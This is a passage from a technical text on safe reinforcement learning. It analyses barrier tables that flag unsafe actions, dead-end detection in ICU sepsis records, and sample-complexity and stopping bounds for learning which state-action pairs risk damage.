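In state 3 of the example, the caps are 1 for a and 0.8 for b. The "secure random walk", which picks actions in proportion to their caps, would take b four times in nine, so an agent that must have zero probability of damage could not use it. In state 2 the caps are 0.8 and 0, which sum to less than 1, so no policy can respect both. The random walk rescales them to sum to 1 and takes a every time, which is the right choice but exceeds a's cap of 0.8. Whenever the caps in a state sum to less than 1, the promised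 bound cannot be met, and the cap is better treated as advice on how to spread exploration than as a safety guarantee.

The cap also depends on how far learning has progressed. In the untrained table it is 1 for every action, so it restricts nothing. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, calculate the cap when the values of the dead-end states have reached only 1 − ε. An action that leads to a dead-end with probability λ then has a guaranteed cap of 1 − (1 − ε)λ instead of 1 − λ. With λ = 0.8 and ε = 0.25, the agent could take the action up to 40% of the time rather than 20%.

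### Dead-ends in hospital records

The 2021 paper applied the idea to patients with sepsis in intensive care, using only past records. The researchers could not try dangerous treatments on patients, so they asked which treatments to avoid rather than which was best. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, and covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. They divided the records into four-hour steps with 44 measurements each. Each action was one of 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

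One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state. A second estimated the smallest achievable probability of death, and a third the largest achievable probability of recovery. If every stay ends in death or recovery, these two probabilities add up to 1, so the third network adds no new information but serves as a check on the second network's errors. Loops cause no problem here either, because a stay in intensive care always ends.

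In theory a dead-end has q = 1, but Fatemi and colleagues raised a red flag when the median estimate over the 25 treatments was at least 0.25 for death and at most 0.75 for recovery. They chose these thresholds to keep both false alarms and misses low, and used the median because treatments that seldom appear in the data easily distort the best value. A red flag therefore falls far short of showing that death was unavoidable, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

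On held-out records of 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, the method classified more than 12% of the treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death as harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. It flagged 2.7% of the patients who died as having entered a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Because survivors outnumbered patients who died by more than nine to one, even this low rate can account for a large share of the flagged patients. If both rates apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived.

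How long a flag lasted was more informative. Among patients who died, 32.6% stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The estimates also began to worsen four to eight hours before the first flag, and the treatments given at that time scored worse than the best fifth of those available. Fatemi and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the deaths may have been preventable. I find the evidence that the estimates warn of death stronger than the evidence that other treatments would have prevented it. The records can show that patients with bad scores tended to die, but not what would have happened if they had been treated differently. The study also had no data from a second hospital on which to test its findings.

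*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) extends this work by estimating the whole distribution of outcomes and averaging over its worst part. It reports warnings 10 hours earlier on average and a 20% increase in detection. Part of such a gain can come from the change of scale. For example, if a patient has a 5% chance of dying, half of the worst tenth of outcomes are deaths, so the averaged estimate is 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 on that estimate is therefore equivalent to 2.5% on the plain probability, and a more sensitive threshold gives earlier warnings. The method also adds a penalty against overrating treatments missing from the data, which could improve the estimates themselves.

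*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a related score for vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot commands. It scores a candidate action partly by the logarithm of its "feasible-future mass", which is positive if the robot's existing policy has some chance of continuing safely to success and zero if it has none. The paper proves that two candidates can have the same likelihood, immediate reward and immediate cost even though one is a dead end. Only the feasible-future term distinguishes them, because it is log 0 = −∞ for the dead end.

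The barrier function also uses −∞, but assigns it to every pair that carries any risk of failure, whereas log(1 − q) is −∞ only when failure is certain. In the three-state example, log(1 − q) is about −0.22 for (2, a) and −∞ for (2, b), while the barrier is −∞ for both.

### When the number is worth the extra samples

Flagging (2, a) takes five tries on average once state 1's flags are set. Estimating its 0.2 chance of failure with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 400 tries, even if the values of the next states are already correct. If the chance were one in 1,000, estimating it with a standard error of a tenth of its true value would take about 100,000 tries, a hundred times as many as flagging the pair.

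Loops slow convergence further. If state 1 had only one action and the learning rate were 1/(n + 1), its entry would still be about 0.11 below 1 on average after 100 tries, and about 0.011 below after 10,000. The barrier update would flag the same action after two tries on average.

If the agent starts in a safe state and must never suffer damage, the extra precision does not help. The agent will avoid (3, b) whether q is 0.2 or 0.0002, and refining the estimate requires taking the risk repeatedly.

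The estimated chance of failure becomes useful when no safe action is left, for example after a gust of wind or a fault has pushed the agent into state 2. It is also useful when every action carries some risk, because a complete barrier table would then flag every action. Intensive care is close to this case, and ranking treatments by risk is worthwhile there even if the estimates are rough. Taking the samples from a simulator or existing records also avoids further harm.

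A designer may also accept a small probability of failure, and then needs an estimate of that probability to compare with the limit. Checking each action separately is not enough to keep the overall probability within the limit, because a rule that allowed any pair with q up to 0.25 would let the agent in the example go back and forth between states 3 and 2 until it fell into state 1. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields, which are filters that override an agent's risky choices, and judges a shield by the failure probability of the worst policy it allows.

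An agent can learn both tables from the same transitions. It can choose among the unflagged actions in states that have any, and otherwise choose the action with the smallest q.

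## How many samples are needed when any pair can be tried

The barrier update eventually flags every unsafe pair. How many samples this takes is easiest to work out under generative access, where the learner can sample a transition from any pair it chooses. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this setting removes the need for exploration. The total then depends only on how many tries each pair needs and the order in which the flags can appear.

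### One state and several actions

Suppose there is one state with K actions, and action a causes damage with probability μ_a each time it is tried. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem. No action leads to another state, so action a is unsafe exactly when μ_a is above zero. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, proposed trying the remaining actions repeatedly and dropping each one the first time it causes damage. The barrier update does the same when there is only one state.

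The number of tries up to and including the first damage has a geometric distribution, with mean 1/μ_a. An action that does harm one time in ten therefore lasts ten tries on average. Adding these means over the unsafe actions limits the exposure, which is the number of times the learner has tried an unsafe action, whether or not damage followed:

E[exposure] ≤ sum over unsafe actions of 1/μ_a

The limit holds at every moment, however the learner chooses among the remaining actions. The 2020 paper called this count the "handicap", and Castellano and colleagues renamed it in their later work on limited exposure. Damage events are even easier to count, since each unsafe action causes exactly one before the learner drops it.

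Safe actions don't add to the exposure, but they do slow the search down because the learner spends tries on them too. Suppose that M of the K actions are unsafe, that each of these causes damage with probability at least μ, and that the learner picks uniformly among the actions it has not dropped. After it has dropped i of them, K − i remain and M − i of those are unsafe, so the next try exposes one with probability at least μ(M − i)/(K − i). Adding up the expected waits gives a bound on the total time T:

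E[T] ≤ (1/μ) [ K/M + (K − 1)/(M − 1) + ⋯ + (K − M + 1)/1 ] = (1/μ) [ M + (K − M) H_M ]

where H_M = 1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/M. With ten actions, two of which cause damage one time in ten, the expected time is 140 tries, of which 20 go to the unsafe actions. With a hundred actions and the same two culprits, the time rises to 1,490 tries, but the exposure is still 20.

The theorem in the work on limited exposure mistakenly has log(M + 1) where this formula has H_M. The natural logarithm of M + 1 is always smaller than H_M, so the theorem's bound can be too low. In the ten-action case, it gives 108 tries when the true average is 140. The bound is correct if the logarithm is base 2.

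The same theorem covers learners that don't choose uniformly, as long as every remaining action gets at least a fraction λ of its uniform share. The bound on time is then 1/λ times as large, but the exposure limit does not change. For example, a learner that takes its preferred action nine times in ten, and otherwise picks uniformly from all remaining actions, has λ = 0.1 and may need ten times as long.

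These limits differ from those in the usual bandit problem, where the aim is to find the action with the highest average reward. Castellano and colleagues note that the number of tries spent on inferior actions in that problem must keep growing, roughly as the logarithm of time. An action slightly worse than the best can look better over any finite run, so the learner has to keep checking. In contrast, a single damage event is enough to show that an action is unsafe, and the learner doesn't need to test it again.

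The 2020 paper acknowledges that the limits depend on the damage probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. The learner is sure to finish, but it can't use the formula to tell when it has finished. The next section explains what else a stopping rule needs.

The average is 140 tries, but some runs can take much longer. *Tail bounds for sums of geometric and exponential variables* (Janson, 2017) proves that a sum of independent geometric waiting times reaches c times its mean with probability at most e^(1−c). Setting this bound equal to a chosen failure probability δ gives c = 1 + log(1/δ). For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and c is about 4, so the learner in the ten-action case finishes within 560 tries at least 95% of the time. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases c only to 7.9.

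### Many states

When there are several states, a transition can be evidence of danger that the learner cannot yet recognise. The layers of unsafe states described earlier, in their corrected definition, give an order in which the flags can appear. These layers are labelled S₁ to S_L, where L is the lag. The safe states form a final group, S_{L+1}, which needs its own stage because a safe state may still have unsafe actions.

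Castellano and colleagues analyse a learner that always samples uniformly from its unflagged pairs. If ρ is a lower bound on every non-zero outcome probability, they prove that the expected number of samples until the table equals B* satisfies

E[T] ≤ (L + 1) × (|S||A| / ρ) × log(|S||A| + 1)

The proof has three steps. The first supposes that the learner draws uniformly from all pairs, flagged or not, and ignores any draw that lands on a flagged one. The remaining draws are still uniform over the unflagged pairs, so T has the same distribution as before. The full sequence of draws no longer depends on the table, so one can give two different learners the same sequence and compare them.

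The second step compares the real learner with a slower one that is given the layers in advance. The slower learner adds flags only in S₁ until it has flagged every pair there, then only in S₂, and so on. It follows the same rule as the real learner but skips some flags, so given the same draws, it never has a flag that the real learner lacks. It therefore cannot finish before the real learner, and any upper bound on its time also applies to the real learner.

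In the third step, each stage of the slower learner becomes a bandit problem. Suppose it is working on layer l. Every state in the earlier layers already has all its flags, so each unsafe pair in layer l reveals itself with probability at least ρ per try, either by causing damage or by leading to one of those states. At most |S||A| pairs are still unflagged, and at most |S_l||A| of them remain to be found in this layer, where |S_l| is the number of states in it. The bandit formula then limits the stage to (|S||A|/ρ) × H_n samples, with n = |S_l||A|. Adding the stages gives a tighter bound, which appears in the paper's appendix:

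E[T] ≤ (|S||A| / ρ) × [ H_n₁ + H_n₂ + ⋯ + H_n₍L+1₎ ]

The main theorem replaces every term in the brackets with log(|S||A| + 1). This repeats the error with the logarithm, but the theorem still holds if there is at least one unsafe layer. The |S||A| pairs are divided among L + 1 groups, whereas the theorem counts all of them in every group, and this overcount more than offsets the error.

For a guarantee with confidence 1 − δ, the bound is again multiplied by 1 + log(1/δ). The corollary's proof treats T as a sum of geometric variables, which isn't quite accurate because the waiting time for one flag can depend on which pair was flagged before it. But the slower learner's waits are never longer, in distribution, than independent geometric waits with the success probabilities used in the proof, so Janson's result still applies.

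The bound grows slightly faster than the size of the table. For the simulated robot described earlier, with 28,224 pairs, it is about 580,000 samples if L = 1 and ρ = 1, or about 20 per pair. A long chain of unsafe states raises the bound. If at least one state is safe, L + 1 can be as large as |S|, and the bound then grows with the square of the number of states.

Exposure has the same bound as T, since the learner cannot try unsafe pairs more often than it samples, and after time T no unflagged unsafe pairs remain. The number of damage events has a much tighter bound. Each damage event flags a previously unflagged pair, so the total can never exceed the number of pairs that can cause damage immediately. This bound doesn't depend on ρ or L, and it holds on every run, not just on average.

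### The three-state example, stage by stage

In the running example there are six pairs, L is 2 and the smallest outcome probability is 0.2, for the move from state 2 to state 1 under action a. The main bound is therefore

3 × (6 / 0.2) × log 7 ≈ 175 samples

The tighter bound is 30 × 4.5 = 135, because each of the three groups has one state and two actions and so contributes H₂ = 1.5. With δ = 0.05, the factor of about 4 raises the 175 to about 700.

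The example is small enough to calculate the expected time exactly. The five flags have to appear in stages, as in the run by hand: two in state 1, then two in state 2, then the one on (3, b).

| Stage | Unflagged pairs at the start | Chance that a sample adds the flag | Expected samples | Expected tries of unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flag in state 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 5 |
| Second flag in state 1 | 5 | 1/10 | 10 | 8 |
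| First flag in state 2 | 4 | 3/10 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| Second flag in state 2 | 3 | 1/3 or 1/15 | 13 | 8.67 |
| Flag on (3, b) | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 34.3 | 25.2 |

At the start, two of the six pairs can cause damage, each with probability 0.5, so a sample adds a flag with probability (2/6) × 0.5 = 1/6. After one of those two is flagged, only one of the five remaining pairs can cause damage, so the probability falls to (1/5) × 0.5 = 1/10.

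In state 2, action b always leads to state 1, and action a does so one time in five. With four unflagged pairs, each sample has a (1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.3 chance of producing a flag. The length of the fourth stage depends on which action was flagged first. Five times in six it is b, and flagging a then takes 15 samples on average. Otherwise it is a, and flagging b takes 3 on average. The fourth stage therefore takes (5/6) × 15 + (1/6) × 3 = 13 samples on average.

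The last column follows from (3, a) being the only safe pair. It is always one of the unflagged pairs, so when six pairs are unflagged, the learner takes five in six of its samples from unsafe pairs. When five are unflagged, it takes four in five from unsafe pairs, and so on.

Of the 25.2 unsafe tries, exactly two cause damage, one for each action in state 1.

The learner also learns nothing from many of the unsafe tries, because it makes them too early. If it knew the right order and tried only pairs that were ready to be flagged, it would need 2 + 2 tries in state 1, 5 + 1 in state 2 and 1 in state 3, or 11 in all. It makes the other 14 tries in states 2 and 3 before it has all the flags it needs to interpret them. The order of tries doesn't affect the final exposure in a bandit, but it does when harm is delayed. Storing transitions, as suggested earlier, would reduce this waste, which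 is one argument for learning a model.

The bound of 175 is about five times the true average. Replacing the logarithms with H₂ lowers it to 135. Counting the pairs left at each stage, instead of assuming six every time, lowers it to 75. The rest of the gap arises because the bound assumes that each try of an unsafe pair has only a one-in-five chance of showing that it is unsafe, while for most unsafe pairs the chance is at least half. Castellano and colleagues call the theorem's bound loose and say its main purpose is to show that the time is finite.

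The expected time depends heavily on the rarest outcome. If (2, a) leads to state 1 with probability 0.001 instead of 0.2, the expected time rises from 34 samples to about 3,020, and nearly all of the increase comes from waiting for that one transition. The exposure rises to about 2,015 tries, but exactly two damage events still occur.

### What ρ has to cover

The theorem defines ρ as a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Its proof also uses ρ as a lower bound on the probability of damage, which the definition does not justify. For example, suppose there is one state and two actions that always return to it. One action is harmless, and the other causes damage once in a million tries. Every transition has probability 1, so the definition allows ρ = 1, and the bound is only a few samples. The learner needs two million on average, because it tries the harmless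 action half the time.

The fix is to make ρ a lower bound on every non-zero outcome probability, where an outcome includes the damage signal. Castellano and colleagues state the condition this way in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, using the joint probability of next state and damage, p(s′, d | s, a). The calculation for the three-state example also meets this condition, since the probability of damage in state 1 is 0.5.

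No method can avoid the dependence on 1/ρ. If an action causes damage with probability ρ and is otherwise indistinguishable from a safe one, the chance of seeing no damage in n tries is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. Any method therefore needs about 3/ρ tries to detect the action with 95% probability, which is three million tries for ρ = 10⁻⁶.

### Comparison with finding a near-optimal policy

Castellano and colleagues claim that learning the barrier function is "much more efficient" than learning a policy that collects nearly as much reward as possible. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected return is within ε of the best achievable. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019), finding one takes at most about

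|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. The rate is minimax optimal, which means that no algorithm can improve on it for the hardest environments.

Model-free methods can also reach this rate. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022) cites an earlier one that does, and proves that another comes close. But Chen and colleagues add that standard versions of Q-learning fall short of the optimal rate in some regimes, so a designer who used one could need more samples.

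Both formulas are proportional to |S||A|, so the comparison comes down to the cost per pair. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the factor 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) is 10⁵. In the three-state example 1/ρ is only 5, and the barrier is far cheaper. But with ρ = 10⁻⁶ the factor 1/ρ is 10⁶, ten times the cost of near-optimality even before one multiplies by L + 1. If we ignore logarithms and constants, the barrier has the smaller formula only when

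ρ > (L + 1)(1 − γ)³ ε²

For L = 2 and the same γ and ε, the threshold is 3 × 10⁻⁵. Raising γ to 0.99 lengthens the horizon and lowers the threshold to 3 × 10⁻⁸, which favours the barrier. So the claim is not true in general, and the remark containing it leaves out how small ρ may be.

The constants matter too, which is clear from the environments behind the lower bound. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012) builds pairs of slightly different environments. In each, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step while it stays in a certain state, and it stays there with probability p in one environment and p + α in the other. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the paper's formulas give staying probabilities of about 0.963 and 0.967, and values of about 6.75 and 6.96. Because these values are more than 2ε apart, a learner must tell the two environments apart to get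 the value right to within ε. It needs roughly 7,400 tries for the difference between the two probabilities to equal two standard errors, which is far fewer than 10⁵ but still a lot.

Now suppose that leaving the state counts as damage. The probability of leaving is about 0.037 in one environment and 0.033 in the other, so the barrier update flags the pair after an average of about 27 tries in the first and 31 in the second. The learner doesn't need to know which environment it is in, because the pair is unsafe in both. This is what Castellano and colleagues mean when they describe their problem as detecting transitions rather than estimating them.

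The advantage comes from comparing an action with one whose chance of damage is exactly zero. Detecting a damage probability of 0.001 takes about 1,000 tries. Telling a success rate of 0.501 from one of 0.5 takes more, because even after several hundred thousand tries of each action, the standard error of the difference is still as large as the difference itself. When the gap becomes ten times smaller, the number of tries grows tenfold for detecting damage and a hundredfold for comparing success rates.

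The two tasks also allow different mistakes, so near-optimality can seem to need few samples when ρ is tiny. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, an event that has a one-in-a-million chance per step and wipes out all later reward lowers the expected return by at most about 0.0001. A learner aiming for ε = 0.1 can ignore it and still succeed. Its policy may then include actions that the strict constraint forbids, so its smaller sample count does not give the same result.

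Adding a penalty for damage could make the algorithm account for it. If damage has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step, the penalty must exceed 10,000 to lower the expected return by more than 0.1. But the sample formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and grows with the square of their range, so a penalty of that size raises the number of samples needed per pair from 10⁵ to 10¹³. An algorithm that exploited the rarity of damage would need fewer. Still, for finding exactly which pairs are unsafe, waiting for damage and flagging the pair takes far fewer samples than using a penalty, even though it may take a million tries.

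In practice, generative access usually means a simulator, where a million tries may require only computing time. But the simulator has to include the rare outcome. If its designers left out a fault that occurs once in a million steps, the outcome has probability zero in the simulator, and the learner will never flag the pair as unsafe, however many samples it takes.

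## Learning from whole episodes, and deciding when to stop

Outside a simulator, an agent can seldom choose the state in which its next trial takes place. It starts wherever the environment puts it and must take actions to reach the state where it can test a given pair. One such run, from a starting state to an end point, is an episode. The barrier update stays the same because it works on single transitions, but which pairs the agent tries, and how often, now depends on which states it can reach.

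### What the agent can reach

Suppose every episode of the three-state example begins in state 3, and the agent picks at random among the unflagged actions. An episode ends when damage occurs or when the agent arrives in a state whose actions are all flagged. The first two episodes end with damage in state 1, once for each action there. In each of the next two, the agent arrives in state 1, so it flags the action it just took in state 2, and the episode ends without damage. In the fifth, it arrives in state 2, where both actions are now flagged, so it flags (3, b), which completes the table.

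These five episodes take 34 steps on average, about 24 of them on unsafe pairs. Under generative access the averages were 34 and 25. Having to travel to the unsafe states increases neither number here, because random behaviour in state 3 leads to those states anyway.

In other environments the agent may never see some of the unsafe pairs. If (3, b) in the example instead caused damage half the time and otherwise led to state 2, the agent's first try of b would cause damage and flag the pair in half of all runs. The agent would then stay in state 3 forever. It would behave safely, but most of its table would be wrong because the four unsafe pairs in states 1 and 2 would keep their initial zeros.

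This holds more generally. The earlier proof that missing flags eventually appear assumes that the agent keeps trying every unflagged pair, and in episodes it can do that only for pairs it can reach. Those pairs end up with the right labels, provided that episodes are long enough and the starting state keeps an unflagged action. For any other pair, a zero means only that the agent hasn't tried it. This matters if the starting state changes, or if something pushes the agent into a state that its own actions would never have reached.

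Random starting states give better coverage, but they also lead to damage in states the agent might otherwise never have visited. In the changed example, random starts lead to three damage events before the table is complete, whereas an agent that always starts in state 3 may have only one. Castellano and colleagues drew starting states uniformly when they trained their simulated robot, and ended each episode on damage or after 100 steps.

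A time limit restricts coverage too, because the agent never tries a pair that is more than 100 steps from every starting state. It can also make estimated failure probabilities too low if running out of time is counted as a safe ending. For example, the agent would learn that a car approaching a wall at step 100 is in no danger. The last transition before the time limit should therefore be treated like any other, with the next state's entries included in the target.

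### Each damage event removes a pair for good

The cap on damage events under generative access also holds when the agent learns from episodes. As long as the agent takes only unflagged actions, each state-action pair can cause damage at most once, because it is flagged afterward. The number of damage events therefore cannot exceed the number of directly damaging pairs.

A similar argument bounds the number of episodes that end early. An episode that ends in a fully flagged state also produces a new flag, on the pair that led there. So every episode ends with a new flag unless it runs out of time or begins in a fully flagged state, and the number of episodes that end with a new flag is at most the number of unsafe pairs.

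All of this requires ending the episode when the agent reaches a fully flagged state. In a simulator, that takes one line of code. On a road, someone or something else has to take over, which is impossible when the car is one metre from a wall. An agent that can't stop must take a flagged action, and any damage that follows leaves the table unchanged because the pair is already flagged. If the agent in the example had to continue from every fully flagged state, choosing the less risky action where there is one, the expected number of damage events over the five episodes would rise from 2 to 4.2.

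The cap on crashes also becomes less useful as the table grows, because it rises with the number of state-action pairs. With 28,224 pairs, the robot would crash in at most 28,224 of its two million training episodes, or 1.4%, if no episode continued from a fully flagged state. Halving the width of the cells would quadruple both the number of pairs and the cap.

### Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration

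The cap limits the damage but not the number of episodes needed to find every reachable unsafe pair. Zuo and colleagues study that number with an algorithm called Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration (SVAE). Each episode has H steps and begins in the same state. Each action has a random cost between 0 and 1, and breaks the constraint if its mean cost c exceeds a known threshold τ.

Their backward recursion, which an earlier section introduced, counts every state as safe after the last step. In symbols, the safe actions at step h are

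A_safe(s, h) = { a : c(s, a, h) ≤ τ, and every possible next state is safe at step h + 1 }

The learner knows neither the mean costs nor the possible next states, so SVAE replaces both with optimistic stand-ins. For the cost it uses a lower confidence bound,

ĉ − √(2ι/n), with ι = log(32 S²AHK/δ)

where ĉ is the average cost over n tries, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, K is the number of episodes and δ is the permitted chance of error. For the next states, it uses those it has observed so far. It repeats the whole backward pass before every episode. An action remains a candidate until its cost bound rises above τ or one of its observed next states runs out of candidates.

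SVAE chooses the candidate with the highest optimistic estimate of future reward. That estimate includes a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the action is tried more often and is smaller when rewards and next-state values have varied little. The cost bound is not adjusted for low variance, because an action with a rare high cost shows no variance until that cost first appears. If a state has no candidates, SVAE picks the action with the highest estimate among all actions instead of stopping, so the cap above does not apply to SVAE.

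SVAE is model-based. It counts how often each pair has led to each next state at each step, turns the counts into estimated transition probabilities and plans with them. Storing the counts in a dense array takes memory proportional to S²AH. With 100-step episodes and a table the size of the robot's, that is about ten billion numbers, compared with 28,224 bits for the barrier.

### The cost of identifying an unsafe action

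The analysis rests on a quantity κ, which measures how many tries it takes to expose an unsafe action. If the action's own mean cost is above the threshold,

κ(s, a) = 1 / (c − τ)²

Otherwise the action is unsafe only because it can lead to a state s′ with no safe action. To expose it, the learner has to reach s′ and rule out every action there:

κ(s, a) = min over such s′ of [ κ(s′) / P(s′ | s, a) ]

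where κ(s′) is the sum of κ over the actions in s′. Summing κ over all the unsafe actions in states that a safe policy can reach, separately for each step, gives the identification complexity C.

In the three-state example with τ = 0, each of the two actions in state 1 has a mean cost of 0.5 and therefore a κ of 4, so the state's total is 8. In state 2, action b always leads to state 1 and also has a κ of 8, while action a has a κ of 8/0.2 = 40. The total for state 2 is 48, which is also the κ of (3, b). The pair (3, b) is safe on the last two steps of an episode, because the episode ends before damage can follow. That leaves eight steps in a ten-step episode, so C is 8 × 48 = 384. Much of this total comes from learning each step separately, which the barrier table does not do.

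Dividing by P(s′ | s, a) accounts for the extra tries needed to reach s′, and this factor multiplies along a chain. Take four states in a row with one action each. In the first three, the action leads to the next state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a harmless state where the episode runs out. In the fourth, the action always causes damage, so the gap between cost and threshold is 1. Working backwards, κ is 1 for the fourth state, 10 for the third, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the first. The learner needs about 1,000 tries of the first action because only one in 1,000 leads to damage.

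Under generative access, the learner could test the fourth state directly and then work backwards. That takes 1 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 31 tries on average, or 95 if it samples uniformly from the unflagged pairs, including the one in the harmless state. The average numbers of tries for the rare steps are added because the learner can start anywhere, whereas they would be multiplied if it had to travel through the chain. With ten links instead of three, the learner would need about 100 tries with generative access and about ten billion without it.

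The figure of 1,000 also depends on the learner remembering its transitions. An agent that applies the barrier update once to each transition, in the order they occur, flags only the fourth state on its first complete passage. It needs another complete passage to flag the third. Flagging the second then takes 100 more tries and flagging the first takes another 10, for a total of 2,110 tries of the first action. Applying the updates in reverse order at the end of each episode avoids the extra 1,110 tries, because a single complete passage then flags the whole chain.

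Long chains of unlikely steps seldom end in damage, which also makes them hard to discover. In this chain, κ is exactly one over the probability that trying the first action ends in damage. An agent that discovers the chain by trial and error tries an unsafe pair about a thousand times but suffers one damage event.

Zuo and colleagues observed this pattern in a two-step environment where the more rewarding of two actions led with probability p to a state in which both actions exceeded the cost threshold by 0.2. They lowered p from 0.40 to 0.05 and ran SVAE for 10,000 episodes with 20 random seeds. The average number of tries of this unsafe action rose from 117 to 932, but visits to the bad state stayed at 46.5 and the total violation stayed at 9.3.

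For a strict constraint with a binary signal, κ overstates the difficulty of learning the last link. An action that causes damage one time in 100 has a κ of 10,000 when τ is zero, yet the barrier update flags it after 100 tries on average. The square in κ comes from having to distinguish a mean slightly above the threshold from one slightly below, which isn't necessary when the threshold is zero. SVAE's confidence test adds a further factor. In the chain, with 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the lower bound on the final cost stays at or below zero until the agent has observed that cost more than 45 times. This takes over 45,000 tries of the first action, even though the first observation already proved that the cost is above zero.

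### Regret, violations and lower bounds

SVAE's main guarantee concerns regret, the total reward that the learner gives up over K episodes compared with the best safe policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with high probability it is at most

√( SAH × min(V, K Var*) ) + S √( AH³ × min(K, C) ) + S²AH²

Var* is the largest variance of the total reward under any safe policy, and V is the variance that the learner encounters before its first unsafe action in each episode. The first term comes from learning about reward, and the second comes from learning what is safe. Safety constraints can shrink the first term by ruling out the branches where rewards vary. If every safe policy has a predictable return, regret in a given environment grows only as a power of log K.

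The second term comes from a limit on the number of episodes in which the agent takes any unsafe action, which is at most C times a logarithmic factor. To prove this, Zuo and colleagues follow each unsafe action along a path to the costs that reveal it as unsafe. They count each completed path as 1/q tries, where q is the probability of completing it. On average, the total equals the number of times the agent took the path's first action, and the cost test limits the number of completed paths.

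A second guarantee bounds violations, measured as the total amount by which mean costs exceed the threshold. In general, violations grow no faster than H√(SAK) + S²AH². If every action that breaks the threshold does so by at least Δ, the bound becomes SAH/Δ + S²AH², with logarithmic growth in K. The S²AH² term covers the steps the agent spends in states without candidates. Each such stretch begins with a transition the agent had never seen from that state-action pair at that step, and the number of such transitions is finite.

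These bounds are loose for a problem as simple as the three-state example. With 1,000 episodes of ten steps and δ = 0.05, the explicit version of the second bound allows a total violation of about 6,800, but no agent starting in state 3 could exceed 4,000. The barrier update, with episodes that end in fully flagged states, allows two damage events. SVAE solves a harder problem, since the barrier update is no use when the threshold is above zero and costs are noisy. But a designer who has a reliable binary signal and wants zero damage gets a far better limit from the barrier update.

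How much of the regret is unavoidable? The paper proves that for any algorithm there are environments in which expected regret is at least of order

√( SAHK Var* ) + √( SAH × min(K, C) )

The proof uses two families of environments. In one, the learner has to find the action with a slightly higher chance of reward, and in the other, the only safe action in each of several states. The learner therefore loses reward while learning what is safe, even when the return of every safe policy is certain. The second term here is smaller than SVAE's by a factor of H√S, so a better algorithm may exist.

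A separate lower bound is proportional to κ. It applies to any rule that reliably eliminates an unsafe action but seldom eliminates that action once one cost has been changed to make it safe. In certain tree-shaped environments with a threshold of 0.5, such a rule needs at least (κ/32) log(1/(2δ)) tries on average. A chain like the one above with a final gap of 0.25 has a κ of 16,000, so the bound is about 1,150 tries for δ = 0.05.

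In a test on a five-by-five grid with random movement, SVAE's violation per episode fell from 0.383 in the first 500 episodes to 0.047 in the last 500 of 10,000. Its total violation was 7.7% lower than that of SUCBVI, an earlier algorithm that Zuo and colleagues ran with the same safety filter. Its regret, counting only episodes that fell short of the best safe policy, was 44.9% lower. The gain was mostly in reward, as expected when both methods filter actions in the same way. After 10,000 episodes, SVAE was still breaking the constraint, and as a result it earned slightly more reward than the best safe policy. Some unsafe actions were still candidates, and the algorithm does not indicate when all of them have been eliminated.

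### When to stop

A learner that has stopped finding unsafe pairs may have found them all or may have missed some by chance. To tell these apart, it needs ρ, the lower bound on outcome probabilities. The chance that an unsafe pair produces no bad outcome in n tries is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. For ρ = 0.2, this falls below 1% at 21 tries. An outcome with a probability of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 tries to rule out with 95% confidence.

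A trial counts as clean only if it caused no damage and led to a state that still has an unflagged action. The second condition can stop holding later, as it did for (2, b) in the run by hand. Whenever the learner adds a flag, it must therefore either recheck its stored transitions or restart the count for every pair.

Deciding when to stop also requires counting the tries of each pair separately. An agent in the three-state example might repeat a in state 3 for a million steps without a new flag and learn nothing about b. If the learner has stored its transitions and tried every unflagged pair n times, the chance that any unsafe pair remains unflagged is at most N(1 − ρ)ⁿ for a table of N pairs. With six pairs and ρ = 0.2, 29 tries of each are enough for 99% confidence, or at most 174 samples in all. With 28,224 pairs, 67 tries of each are enough, because n grows with the logarithm of N.

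When the agent learns from whole episodes, those tries are hard to get. It reaches the fourth state of the chain once in every 1,000 tries of the first action, so 21 visits take about 21,000 tries. Pairs that the agent never reaches get no certificate.

A designer who needs only one safe policy doesn't have to label the whole table. They only need to find a set of states and actions that the agent never leaves, and test the pairs in that set. In the three-state example, if 21 tries of a in state 3 all return to state 3, that is evidence, at the 99% level, that repeating a forever is safe. An agent could collect this evidence without entering state 2. The other five pairs would stay unlabeled, which is a loss only if some of them are safe and lead to more reward.

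All these numbers depend on ρ, which we cannot learn from the data. Without ρ, we cannot be certain from any finite record that an action is safe, because its chance of damage could be too small to have shown up.

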